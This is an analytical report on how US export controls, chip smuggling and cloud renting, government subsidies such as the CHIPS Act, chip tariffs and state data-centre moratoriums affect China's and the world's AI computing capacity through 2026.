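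Beijing was the main obstacle to imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The United States required the chips to stay inside China, but the Chinese government told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations, and the chips got stuck at customs. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, according to AsiaOne. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

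McGuire argued in late 2025 that Beijing's refusal of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year later, that explanation looks less likely, since Beijing has also held back the H200, the better chip that the tactic was supposed to win. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the debate within China, describes a different motive, the fear among many Chinese commentators that relying on the H200 would let Washington cut off China's AI companies at any time.

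Grunewald was wrong about the mix but may have been roughly right about the total. If Epoch AI's estimate is correct, Huawei alone will make more than 800,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about four times what Grunewald expected from it.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers also get chips that the United States has never approved. According to Nanos and colleagues, SemiAnalysis's data indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on the power figures for H100 and GB200 servers, that would be equivalent to 1.0 to 1.8 million H100s, possibly more than Huawei makes in a year.

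Much of this evidence is private, but trade statistics support part of it. Taiwan records where it ships a server, and China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade between the two as Taiwan does. Some of these servers are ordinary ones, which companies may export freely. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If a typical server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips.

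Epoch AI has estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It listed smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted for false reports and undiscovered cases. It also estimated the size of the resale market from the number of vendors and the size of their deals. The results overlap substantially, but both depend on what journalists and investigators happened to find.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in written evidence that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted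 chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

China's total is still modest by American standards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up supplies to estimate China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same figure from the needs of Chinese AI models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Chinese companies use 20% of their chips' capacity on average. Assuming 40% would halve the estimate to 1.4 million.

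### Rented chips

Renting may give Chinese companies as much compute as smuggling does. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%. Grunewald pointed to one cluster in Southeast Asia that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, rents from Oracle. It could have reached 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026, nearly as much as he expected all of China to acquire that year.

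The November rule covers clusters of this size, but not all rented compute. ByteDance could claim the social media exemption for the systems that recommend TikTok videos, though probably not for training language models. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because no chip leaves the country.

Ending remote access changes who uses the chips but doesn't reduce how many exist. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If they find buyers, the only computing lost is what the chips could have done during the weeks or months they were idle.

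### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls will fail in the long run because they give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to win Chinese customers from Nvidia with a slower chip and worse software.

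Huawei's sales support the objection. The company expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware, projects that Chinese suppliers could take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity that year and is testing a 5-nanometre process. More customers also help Huawei improve its software, since AI developers find faults that its own engineers would miss.

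Huawei's revenue is expected to grow by 60%, less than the 87% growth in the hyperscalers' spending in 2026. Its output of computing power is probably growing more slowly than the number of chips it makes, because the new 950 is slower than the 910C. Huawei made the 950 from smaller dies, probably because SMIC's process produces too many defective large ones.

Defenders of the controls reply that the restrictions on equipment and memory keep the industry from meeting this extra demand. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips it can make for them. Someone who accepts the objection could therefore favour selling finished chips to China while withholding the machines, as the United States tried to do with the H200.

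That attempt suggests that selling more chips would do little to slow Huawei. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing still kept most of the market for Chinese suppliers. Critics can answer that four years of controls had led Beijing to distrust American supply. But Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have protected Huawei to some extent without any controls.

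The objection could still prove right after 2030. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic from 2030, which would pack in more transistors without finer printing. Chinese EUV machines, if engineers succeed in building them, probably won't arrive before 2030 either.

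### Where the refused chips go

Export controls can reduce China's supply of chips without reducing the world's. According to IFP, an order from China takes chips from American customers only if both orders need some of the same inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and the American customer is ready to use it. The same reasoning applies to the world total, because under those conditions another customer can use the inputs that China's order would have taken.

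All three were true of new H200s in 2026. They needed TSMC's wafers and packaging and the same type of HBM as the B200. Suppliers had sold out, and American cloud companies wanted more chips than they could get. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March to wait for Beijing's approval, it reportedly used the capacity for its Rubin chips instead.

Refusing to sell chips to China can increase the world's total computing power, because chipmakers can use the same capacity to make better chips. If Nvidia had made a million H200s for China, the world would have gained 1 million H100-equivalents. By IFP's figures, using the same memory in B200s would have added 1.7 million. The difference of 0.7 million is about 2% of the 33 million H100-equivalents that buyers would add in 2026 at current growth rates. IFP treats the difference as a maximum because its estimate assumes that memory makers can't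 increase their output.

The same argument applies to chipmaking machines. Other chipmakers want more EUV machines than ASML can build, so a machine it is barred from selling to SMIC will go to TSMC, Samsung, Intel or a memory maker. These companies already have the engineers and processes to use it well.

Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents come mostly from SMIC's factories, which don't compete with TSMC for EUV machines, so their output adds to the world total. If the controls led China to build more of these factories than it otherwise would have, the extra production offset some of the computing power the controls took away. The effect is small for now, since Huawei's entire output is less than 3% of what the world adds in 2026.

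### When refused chips are lost

The argument fails for chips that already exist and that nobody else wants at the asking price. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer chips. IFP therefore finds only weak evidence that selling this stock to China would have taken anything from American customers.

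The H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest example of lost computing. If the 600,000 chips, each counted as one H100-equivalent, stay in storage, the world will lose the use of computing equal to slightly more than 1% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. Renting an H200 cost about $4 an hour at the end of 2025, so leaving them idle for a year could waste up to 600,000 × $4 × 8,760 = $21 billion of computing. Beijing's import limits caused this loss, since the United States had approved the sales. Nvidia could still reduce it by selling the chips elsewhere at a discount, if the rules allow.

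Export controls also reduce total chip production when factories have spare capacity. This may have happened in 2022, when the first controls began and Nvidia's sales were flat, but the boom that followed soon used up any spare capacity. If the hyperscalers stop increasing their spending around 2028, as analysts expect, Chinese companies might be the only large buyers who want more chips, and blocking those sales would leave production lines idle.

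A shortage of electricity in America could weaken the argument sooner. If American companies can't get power for all their chips, some of those chips would do more computing in China, which has power to spare. The chips could go to other countries instead, but the November rule makes this harder in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, at least for companies that aren't American.

Export controls also have a slower effect, through investment. A large and dependable Chinese market might have led TSMC and the memory makers to build more factories. This effect can't have mattered much in 2025 and 2026, when construction time was the main limit, but it would matter more over a decade.

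### How large could the effect be?

Nobody can observe the world without controls, but a simple calculation limits how much they can have slowed the total. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022. Suppose that without controls China would have had 25%, that other countries would have bought just as much as they did, and that every chip China missed was never made. The actual world total would then be 0.75 / 0.9 = 83% of what it could have been. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world makes up the difference in

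ln(1 / 0.83) / ln 2.5 = 0.2 years

or about two and a half months. If China would have taken 40% of the world's compute, the delay would be a little over five months. These figures are too high for recent years, when other buyers were waiting for the same chips. They also describe a single setback. For controls to lower the growth rate itself, they would have to take a larger share from the world total every year.

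The effect on China is far larger. IFP modelled two policies for 2026. If the United States exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. The model compares the two countries' shares, so it doesn't show how much compute the world would gain or lose.

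To better estimate the controls' effect, researchers would need to know how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips if they could have bought them freely. McGuire reports that American cloud companies now invest seven times as much as Chinese ones, but the chip shortage is itself one reason the Chinese figure is low. Researchers would also have to estimate how much Beijing would have spent on SMIC and CXMT, and how many Nvidia chips it would have let in, if Washington had never imposed controls. And they would need to include smuggled and rented chips in China's actual total, because omitting them makes the controls look more effective than they are.

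Chip controls and equipment controls also need separate estimates, because they affect Huawei in opposite ways. The data on equipment controls will improve soon. Stocks of foreign dies and memory from before the bans have hidden how much China can make by itself. Once those stocks run out in 2027, Huawei's output will depend on how much SMIC and CXMT can produce and how much HBM smugglers can deliver.

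## Do subsidies add computing power or only move it?

Many governments pay companies to make chips or run data centres on their own territory. Economists call such a subsidy "additional" to the extent that the investment would not have happened without it. A subsidy adds to the world's total computing power only if, without it, companies would have built the factory or data centre later or not built it anywhere.

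Virginia's tax break for data centres drew investment to the state but did little to increase the world's computing power. The state exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, which cost it $928 million in fiscal 2023. Auditors for the state legislature estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But more than 30 other states offer similar exemptions, so most of those data centres would probably have gone to another state, such as Ohio or Texas.

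### Public money beside private spending

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories, mostly through grants, and created a 25% tax credit for building and equipping them. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor. That sum is about half of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026, and 4% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year.

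Public money covers a larger share of some individual fabs, especially in Europe and Japan:

| Factory | Grant | Total cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first three fabs | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
| Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 13% |
| Intel, Magdeburg (cancelled in 2025) | €9.9 billion | €30 billion | 33% |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, first fab | ¥476 billion | about ¥1 trillion | nearly half |
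| TSMC and partners, Dresden | €5 billion | €10 billion | 50% |

The American figures leave out the tax credit, which could be worth far more than the grants. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, counts about $300 billion of planned investment in Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have their fabs. If all of it qualified for the 35% credit, companies would get back $105 billion. The actual amount will be smaller because only fabs that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify.

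### What the CHIPS Act had produced by 2026

The Commerce Department pays most companies in stages, as they complete buildings, install machines and reach production targets. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion. Companies other than Intel, which has a special arrangement, had completed 24 of these milestones, all by the contractual deadline and about half by the date they had originally expected. Another 125 were still in progress.

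Several projects are years behind the schedules companies first announced. The dates and reasons below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

| Project | First planned start | Revised start | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | too few workers able to install equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | uncertain subsidies; then strong AI demand |
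| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 at first | waiting for its award |
| Amkor packaging plant, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | new site and larger project |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | shortages of labour and supplies; environmental review |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | weak demand |

The programme may have caused some of the delay. The Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the Act became law, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it postponed its second fab. Companies negotiating for money also had a reason to complain about slow payments.

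Customers seem to have mattered more than grants. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward by a year because AI companies wanted the chips. Intel had a larger grant, but it postponed its Ohio fab by four years and warned that it might cancel the fab if it couldn't find more customers.

### Would companies have built anyway?

*Has the US Chips Act been a success?* (2024), an analysis by the research firm Semiconductor Intelligence, lists $142 billion of near-term investment in American fabs, most of which companies announced before the CHIPS Act passed. That doesn't prove the companies would have built without help, because they probably expected subsidies. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) dates the rise in chip industry employment to mid-2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act.

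Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, estimate that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core chip industry, about 8% of its earlier workforce. They compared employment in counties that already had chip companies with employment in counties that had other high-tech industries. The United States had about 10% of the world's chip capacity in 2022, so an 8% increase in US capacity would add less than 1% to the world total. The eventual effect should be larger, because the biggest fabs are unfinished and modern fabs need few workers for their output.

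In Maricopa County, *Where the CHIPS Fall* found no measurable net gain in chip manufacturing jobs, because existing plants cut about as many jobs as new ones created. These cuts may reflect Intel's weak sales more than competition from subsidised fabs. Neither study estimates what TSMC would have built in Taiwan with the same money, which we would need to know to tell whether the subsidies increased the world total.

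### The cost of building in America

Estimates of the cost gap vary widely. Boston Consulting Group calculated in 2020 that building an advanced fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40–70% of this gap to other governments' subsidies. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of a wafer from Arizona at less than 10%, because machines account for over two thirds of a wafer's cost and are priced about the same everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company paid 5–20% more for chips made in Arizona.

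The tax credit can more than cover the smaller estimate. If machines and buildings account for two thirds of a wafer's cost, a 35% credit reduces that cost by about 23%. AI companies would barely notice the difference anyway, because the logic die is a small part of an AI chip's cost.

Lost time is a bigger drawback. The engineering firm Exyte found that it takes about 38 months to build a fab in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. If a subsidy persuades TSMC to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the same wafers arrive about a year and a half later. But TSMC is building many fabs in Taiwan at the same time, and the island has limited land, electricity and engineers, so some of the Arizona capacity probably adds to the world's total instead of replacing capacity in Taiwan.

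### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake, then worth $8.9 billion, in Intel in return for money it had mostly awarded as grants. The Commerce Department dropped the construction milestones Intel hadn't yet met. It declared Intel's six projects complete because the company had already spent $7.865 billion, the amount of its award, on eligible costs.

That award makes up 60% of the money the Commerce Department had paid out by April 2026, so most of it had gone to a company that no longer has to finish a particular fab in return.

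The government's stake could still preserve capacity by keeping Intel in manufacturing. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said this term was meant to discourage a sale. If Intel stopped making chips, competitors could buy its EUV machines, but its process technology and half-built fabs would be harder to reuse.

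### China's chip funds

China subsidizes chip companies mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in them. China Policy, a research firm, lists funding rounds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion in total. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* puts total Chinese support from 2014 to 2023 at $142 billion, compared with $55 billion in South Korea, $47 billion in the European Union and $39 billion in the United States. The French think tank Institut Montaigne considers American support comparable to China's once tax credits are included.

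The money has given China a large share of the world's capacity to make mature chips, the older types used in cars, appliances and power equipment. That share is now about half, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But Chinese chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, below the government's target of 70%.

China has achieved much less in advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that only 25–46% of the chips on SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers work, compared with up to 90% at the leading foundries. At a yield of 35%, a wafer produces about 40% as many working chips as it would at 90%. An ordinary foundry would struggle to survive with such low yields, but state support and captive customers let SMIC keep producing.

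State support is also expensive for what it achieves. Kennedy (2026), a China specialist at CSIS, finds that it leads to over-investment and keeps weak companies in business. Corruption cases have brought down several Big Fund executives since 2022. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, links subsidies to 60% of the market share that growing Chinese firms gained across 15 industries over two decades, but finds no significant rise in productivity. In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo reply that Chinese companies now grow mainly on their own profits and shareholders' money.

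Subsidies may add computing power even if productivity is low, since an unprofitable factory can still make useful chips. Chinese fabs are also busy. *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC used nearly 94% of its capacity in the second quarter.

Chinese support probably adds most in memory. The Big Fund's second round owns about 9% of CXMT, TrendForce reports. China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mainly because of CXMT, according to MERICS, a German think tank. This extra supply arrived during a worldwide shortage. But the effect on AI compute is still small. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips with Chinese memory add up to about 495,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Even if none would exist without state support, they are only 1.5% of the AI compute the world adds that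 year.

The Big Fund's third round concentrates on packaging, equipment, materials and AI chips instead of mature fabs. The fund is selling some holdings from its earlier rounds, but it is still increasing its stake in SMIC, the most important foundry (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the European Commission itself forecast 11.7%. Intel cancelled its Magdeburg fab even though Germany had offered to pay a third of the cost. The Dresden fab will make chips for cars and industry, so it will add almost no AI compute.

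Japan's subsidies have produced faster results. TSMC and its partners completed their first Kumamoto fab in 2024, less than two years after construction began. That fab makes mature chips, but TSMC is now building an advanced one next to it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that good experience with the first fab may have influenced the decision to build the second. Japan has also committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. Rapidus would almost certainly not exist without state support, but it needs EUV machines that ASML could otherwise sell to TSMC.

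South Korea relies mainly on tax credits, which reach 20% of investment for large chip companies. The credits support the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, but both have a greater shortage of clean rooms than of cash, so for now the credits may raise their profits more than their output.

### Cheap power and public computers

Chinese local governments also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. For an H100, half-price electricity would reduce the combined cost of chip and power by less than 5%. The discount matters more for Huawei's less efficient chips, and it encourages companies to buy them.

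American sales tax exemptions have a similarly small effect. If every data centre in the country saved 6% on equipment and spent the savings on more chips, the world's computing power would rise by about 4%. When computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, it rises that much in two or three weeks. Even this gain assumes that chipmakers can supply the extra chips. During a shortage, some of the savings would go into higher prices.

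Some governments buy computers themselves. JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer in Germany funded by Germany and the EU, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly equivalent to an H100. That is less than 0.1% of the computing power the world adds in 2026. The EU has proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, all five would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or about 4% of one year's additions. While chips are scarce, these purchases mostly give European researchers and companies chips that someone else would have bought. In a slump, public orders could keep production lines running.

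### Chip tariffs

A tariff makes imported chips more expensive, which is meant to encourage companies to make them at home. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs were a better incentive.

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips but exempted imports for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* (Law360) describes plans for a broader tariff that would spare companies that commit to American manufacturing. The administration was due to review the data centre exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff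 does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The exemption was still under review in late October.

Without it, a 25% tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building a data centre by 15.6%, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA is a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. It claims the tariff would put $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That figure seems high, since AI companies have kept buying despite a much steeper rise in memory prices.

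If the tariff raised prices by 15.6%, companies that didn't cut their budgets would still buy 1 − 1/1.156 = 13.5% less computing power. Because 72% of AI compute goes to the United States, the world's additions would fall by about 10%, a delay of roughly six weeks at 2.5-fold annual growth. The true loss would probably be smaller, because Nvidia could absorb part of the tariff from its profits and companies could install some of the chips abroad. Installing them abroad would move computing out of the United States, which the tariff was supposed to strengthen.

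### Can subsidies loosen a bottleneck before 2030?

A subsidy adds the most computing power when it pays for the stages of chip production that most limit output. Most CHIPS Act money has gone to other stages. By January 2025, about 59% of the awards were for leading-edge logic and 20% for advanced memory, and only nine of the 49 projects involve testing or packaging. If the supply of EUV machines is the main limit, a new logic fab in Arizona uses machines that would otherwise have gone to a fab elsewhere.

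Research on EUV could relieve that constraint, but American support for it has been erratic. The Commerce Department cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research, and an $825 million EUV research centre in New York lost its funding. The department later gave $150 million to xLight, a start-up that wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator. A stronger light source could let each machine print more wafers, but probably not on a large scale before 2030.

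The case is better for subsidies that reduce a chipmaker's risk of being left with a half-empty fab. A government that promised to cover part of the loss could persuade chipmakers to build more than they otherwise would, and the world's total capacity would rise even if the subsidised fabs replaced some built elsewhere. The CHIPS Act grants do little to reduce this risk. They help pay for a fab, but a company without enough customers may still delay building it, as Intel did in Ohio.

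The gain from one more fab would be modest. TSMC designed its first two Arizona fabs to produce about 25,000 wafers a month each. If one such fab were entirely additional, and memory and packaging kept up, it would raise TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by about 15%. That is worth

ln 1.15 / ln 2.5 = 0.15 years

or about eight weeks of growth at the present rate. A dozen additional fabs would matter much more, but they would need far more EUV machines than ASML can spare.

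New subsidies for fabs would also come too late to change growth before 2030. The deadline for the American tax credit gives companies a reason to start building in 2026, but a fab started then won't reach full output until 2029 to 2031. If Congress passed another CHIPS Act in 2027 and the first awards again took two years, fabs that waited for the money would reach full output between 2032 and 2034. Packaging lines, by contrast, take only one or two years to build, and some small suppliers need little money. The CHIPS Act awarded $75 million, about 1% of TSMC's grant, to Absolics, which is developing glass substrates for chip packages. That award could ease a shortage that affects every large AI chip.

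## Can permits and grid rules slow data centres?

Many of the governments that subsidise data centres also decide whether and when companies may build them. They mostly apply ordinary rules on land, pollution, water and electricity, which do not depend on what an AI model can do. These rules can delay a site for years or stop it. So far they have probably reduced the world's computing power only slightly, because a developer who loses one site can usually find another.

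### Approvals for a single site

A developer wants to build a 635-megawatt (MW) data centre at Massena, in northern New York, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre. The local planning board must decide whether to allow its three huge buildings. The plan also includes 316 diesel generators, and that many generally need a state air pollution permit. A data centre may also need permits to draw water from a river or well and to discharge it. The grid operator must study the connection, and state regulators set the terms on which the utility sells the electricity.

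Any of these bodies can hold up a project that all the others have approved. In Tonawanda, near Buffalo, an application for a 300 MW data centre was on hold in June because the state's grid operator had a backlog.

Electricity tariffs can discourage developers even when utilities don't refuse any connections. In 2025 Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts (GW) to 13 GW. Many of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, so the tariff probably stopped less than 17 GW of real projects.

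### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide pause on large data centres in the United States. The order stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for data centres of 50 MW or more, including expansions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A 50 MW site could run about 30,000 H100s.

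The pause lasts until the state finishes a review of data centres' effects on electricity, water, air and noise. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Research includes quantum computing, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The order also exempts applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July. Local governments can keep issuing their own permits, so the order doesn't affect a project that needs no discretionary permit from the state.

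In May, nearly 12 GW of proposed load was waiting for a grid connection in New York. Hochul has said that 30 applications are pending, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The five projects described by the Rockefeller Institute, including Massena and Tonawanda, total 1.6 GW. Hochul's moratorium order will probably also delay a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County if it still needs state permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). But New York has not attracted the biggest data centres so far, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order therefore mainly affects future growth.

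A stricter law may replace the order. In June the legislature passed a one-year pause for data centres of 20 MW or more, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Unlike the order, the bill would exempt projects already under construction. It would also require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable, and create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. On 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*), who has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

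Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill. Her administration suggests that developers provide $1 million in local benefits for each megawatt. A complete AI data centre costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt, so this would add only about 2% to the cost and is unlikely to deter a company that wants the site.

### Maine and other states

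Maine almost acted first when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Lawmakers failed to override her veto, though Maine ended its tax incentives for data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

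Most other bills did not get as far. The table combines the Rockefeller Institute's list with the outcomes given in *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods.

| State | Smallest data centre covered | Proposed end of pause | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 20 MW | November 2027 | passed, then vetoed |
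| New York | 20 MW | after one year | passed, waiting for the governor |
| Virginia | 1 MW | July 2028, or when the grid backlog clears | defeated |
| Georgia | any size | December 2028 | session ended without a vote into law |
| New Hampshire | any size | after one year | defeated |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | June 2027 | failed in committee |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW | November 2029 | missed the deadline |
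| Vermont | 100 MW | 2030 | in committee |
| Pennsylvania | 25 MW | after three years | introduced |

The states whose legislatures passed a pause had few very large data centres. Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, rejected one. States that depend on the industry for tax revenue would lose more from a pause, so the first pauses cover only a small part of the country's planned computing power. That share could grow, since at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or pause in October, according to Campbell.

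Many towns and counties have acted on their own. After a 300 MW project was proposed in Lysander, near Syracuse, more than 350 people came to a meeting where the town board unanimously approved a six-month pause. Oregon chose a milder measure, a one-year suspension of one of its property tax breaks for new data centres.

### Bills, water and noise

Residents worry most about their electricity bills, water and noise. When a utility builds new lines for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, complained to local media that consumers pay for such improvements and the developer does not (Fortune, 2026). The evidence at least partly supports her, since PJM's market monitor blamed data centres for some of the region's recent price rise. Water is a weaker concern nationally but can be a valid one in a dry area. Noise from generators and cooling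 fans affects only the neighbours, but they are often the people who attend planning meetings.

Technology companies reply that refusing data centres loses jobs and helps China. McGuireWoods also blames misinformation based on older designs. That may be a reasonable reply to concerns about water, but it doesn't settle who should pay for new power lines. The jobs argument is weak because data centres create few jobs for their cost. Developers of a 200 MW data centre in Ilion, New York, promise about 274 permanent jobs, some of them in other parts of the development. If the data centre costs $50 billion per gigawatt, that is one job for every $36 million.

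The number of active groups opposing data centres more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reports. In New York, 63% of voters said in September that they wouldn't want a data centre near their area after the pause, but only 2% of likely voters called data centres the most important issue in the race for governor. Politicians may still give the issue more weight than voters do, because candidates in several states have blamed election losses on their support for data centres.

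### Earlier limits in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. It ended the pause in 2022, and in 2023 it chose four projects totalling about 80 MW. Meanwhile, data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,300 MW in 2024, including sites planned or under construction.

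Johor would have attracted some of these projects anyway, because it has cheaper land and power and Chinese companies wanted Nvidia chips outside China. But data centres there grew so much more than Singapore allowed that the pause probably moved more computing than it prevented. Johor later became more selective too, and by late 2024 it had rejected nearly 30% of applications to protect its water and electricity.

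Ireland limited grid connections instead. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to favour data centres that were outside congested areas or could generate their own power. EirGrid then indicated that it would not consider new connections around Dublin until 2028. Irish data centres' electricity use still rose from 4.0 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 7.0 in 2024, or from 14% to 22% of the country's electricity.

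Operators could keep adding servers because they already had contracts for more power than they were using, but their growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Some developers applied for gas connections to generate electricity on site. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand.

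Ireland's limits took about three years to slow growth substantially. American pauses may have a similar lag. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 and later are more exposed to regulatory risk.

### Have American projects moved?

Refusing a data centre site reduces the world's computing power only if usable sites are scarcer than chips. Chips were scarcer in 2026, so a company that lost a site could usually install the same chips elsewhere, perhaps after a delay.

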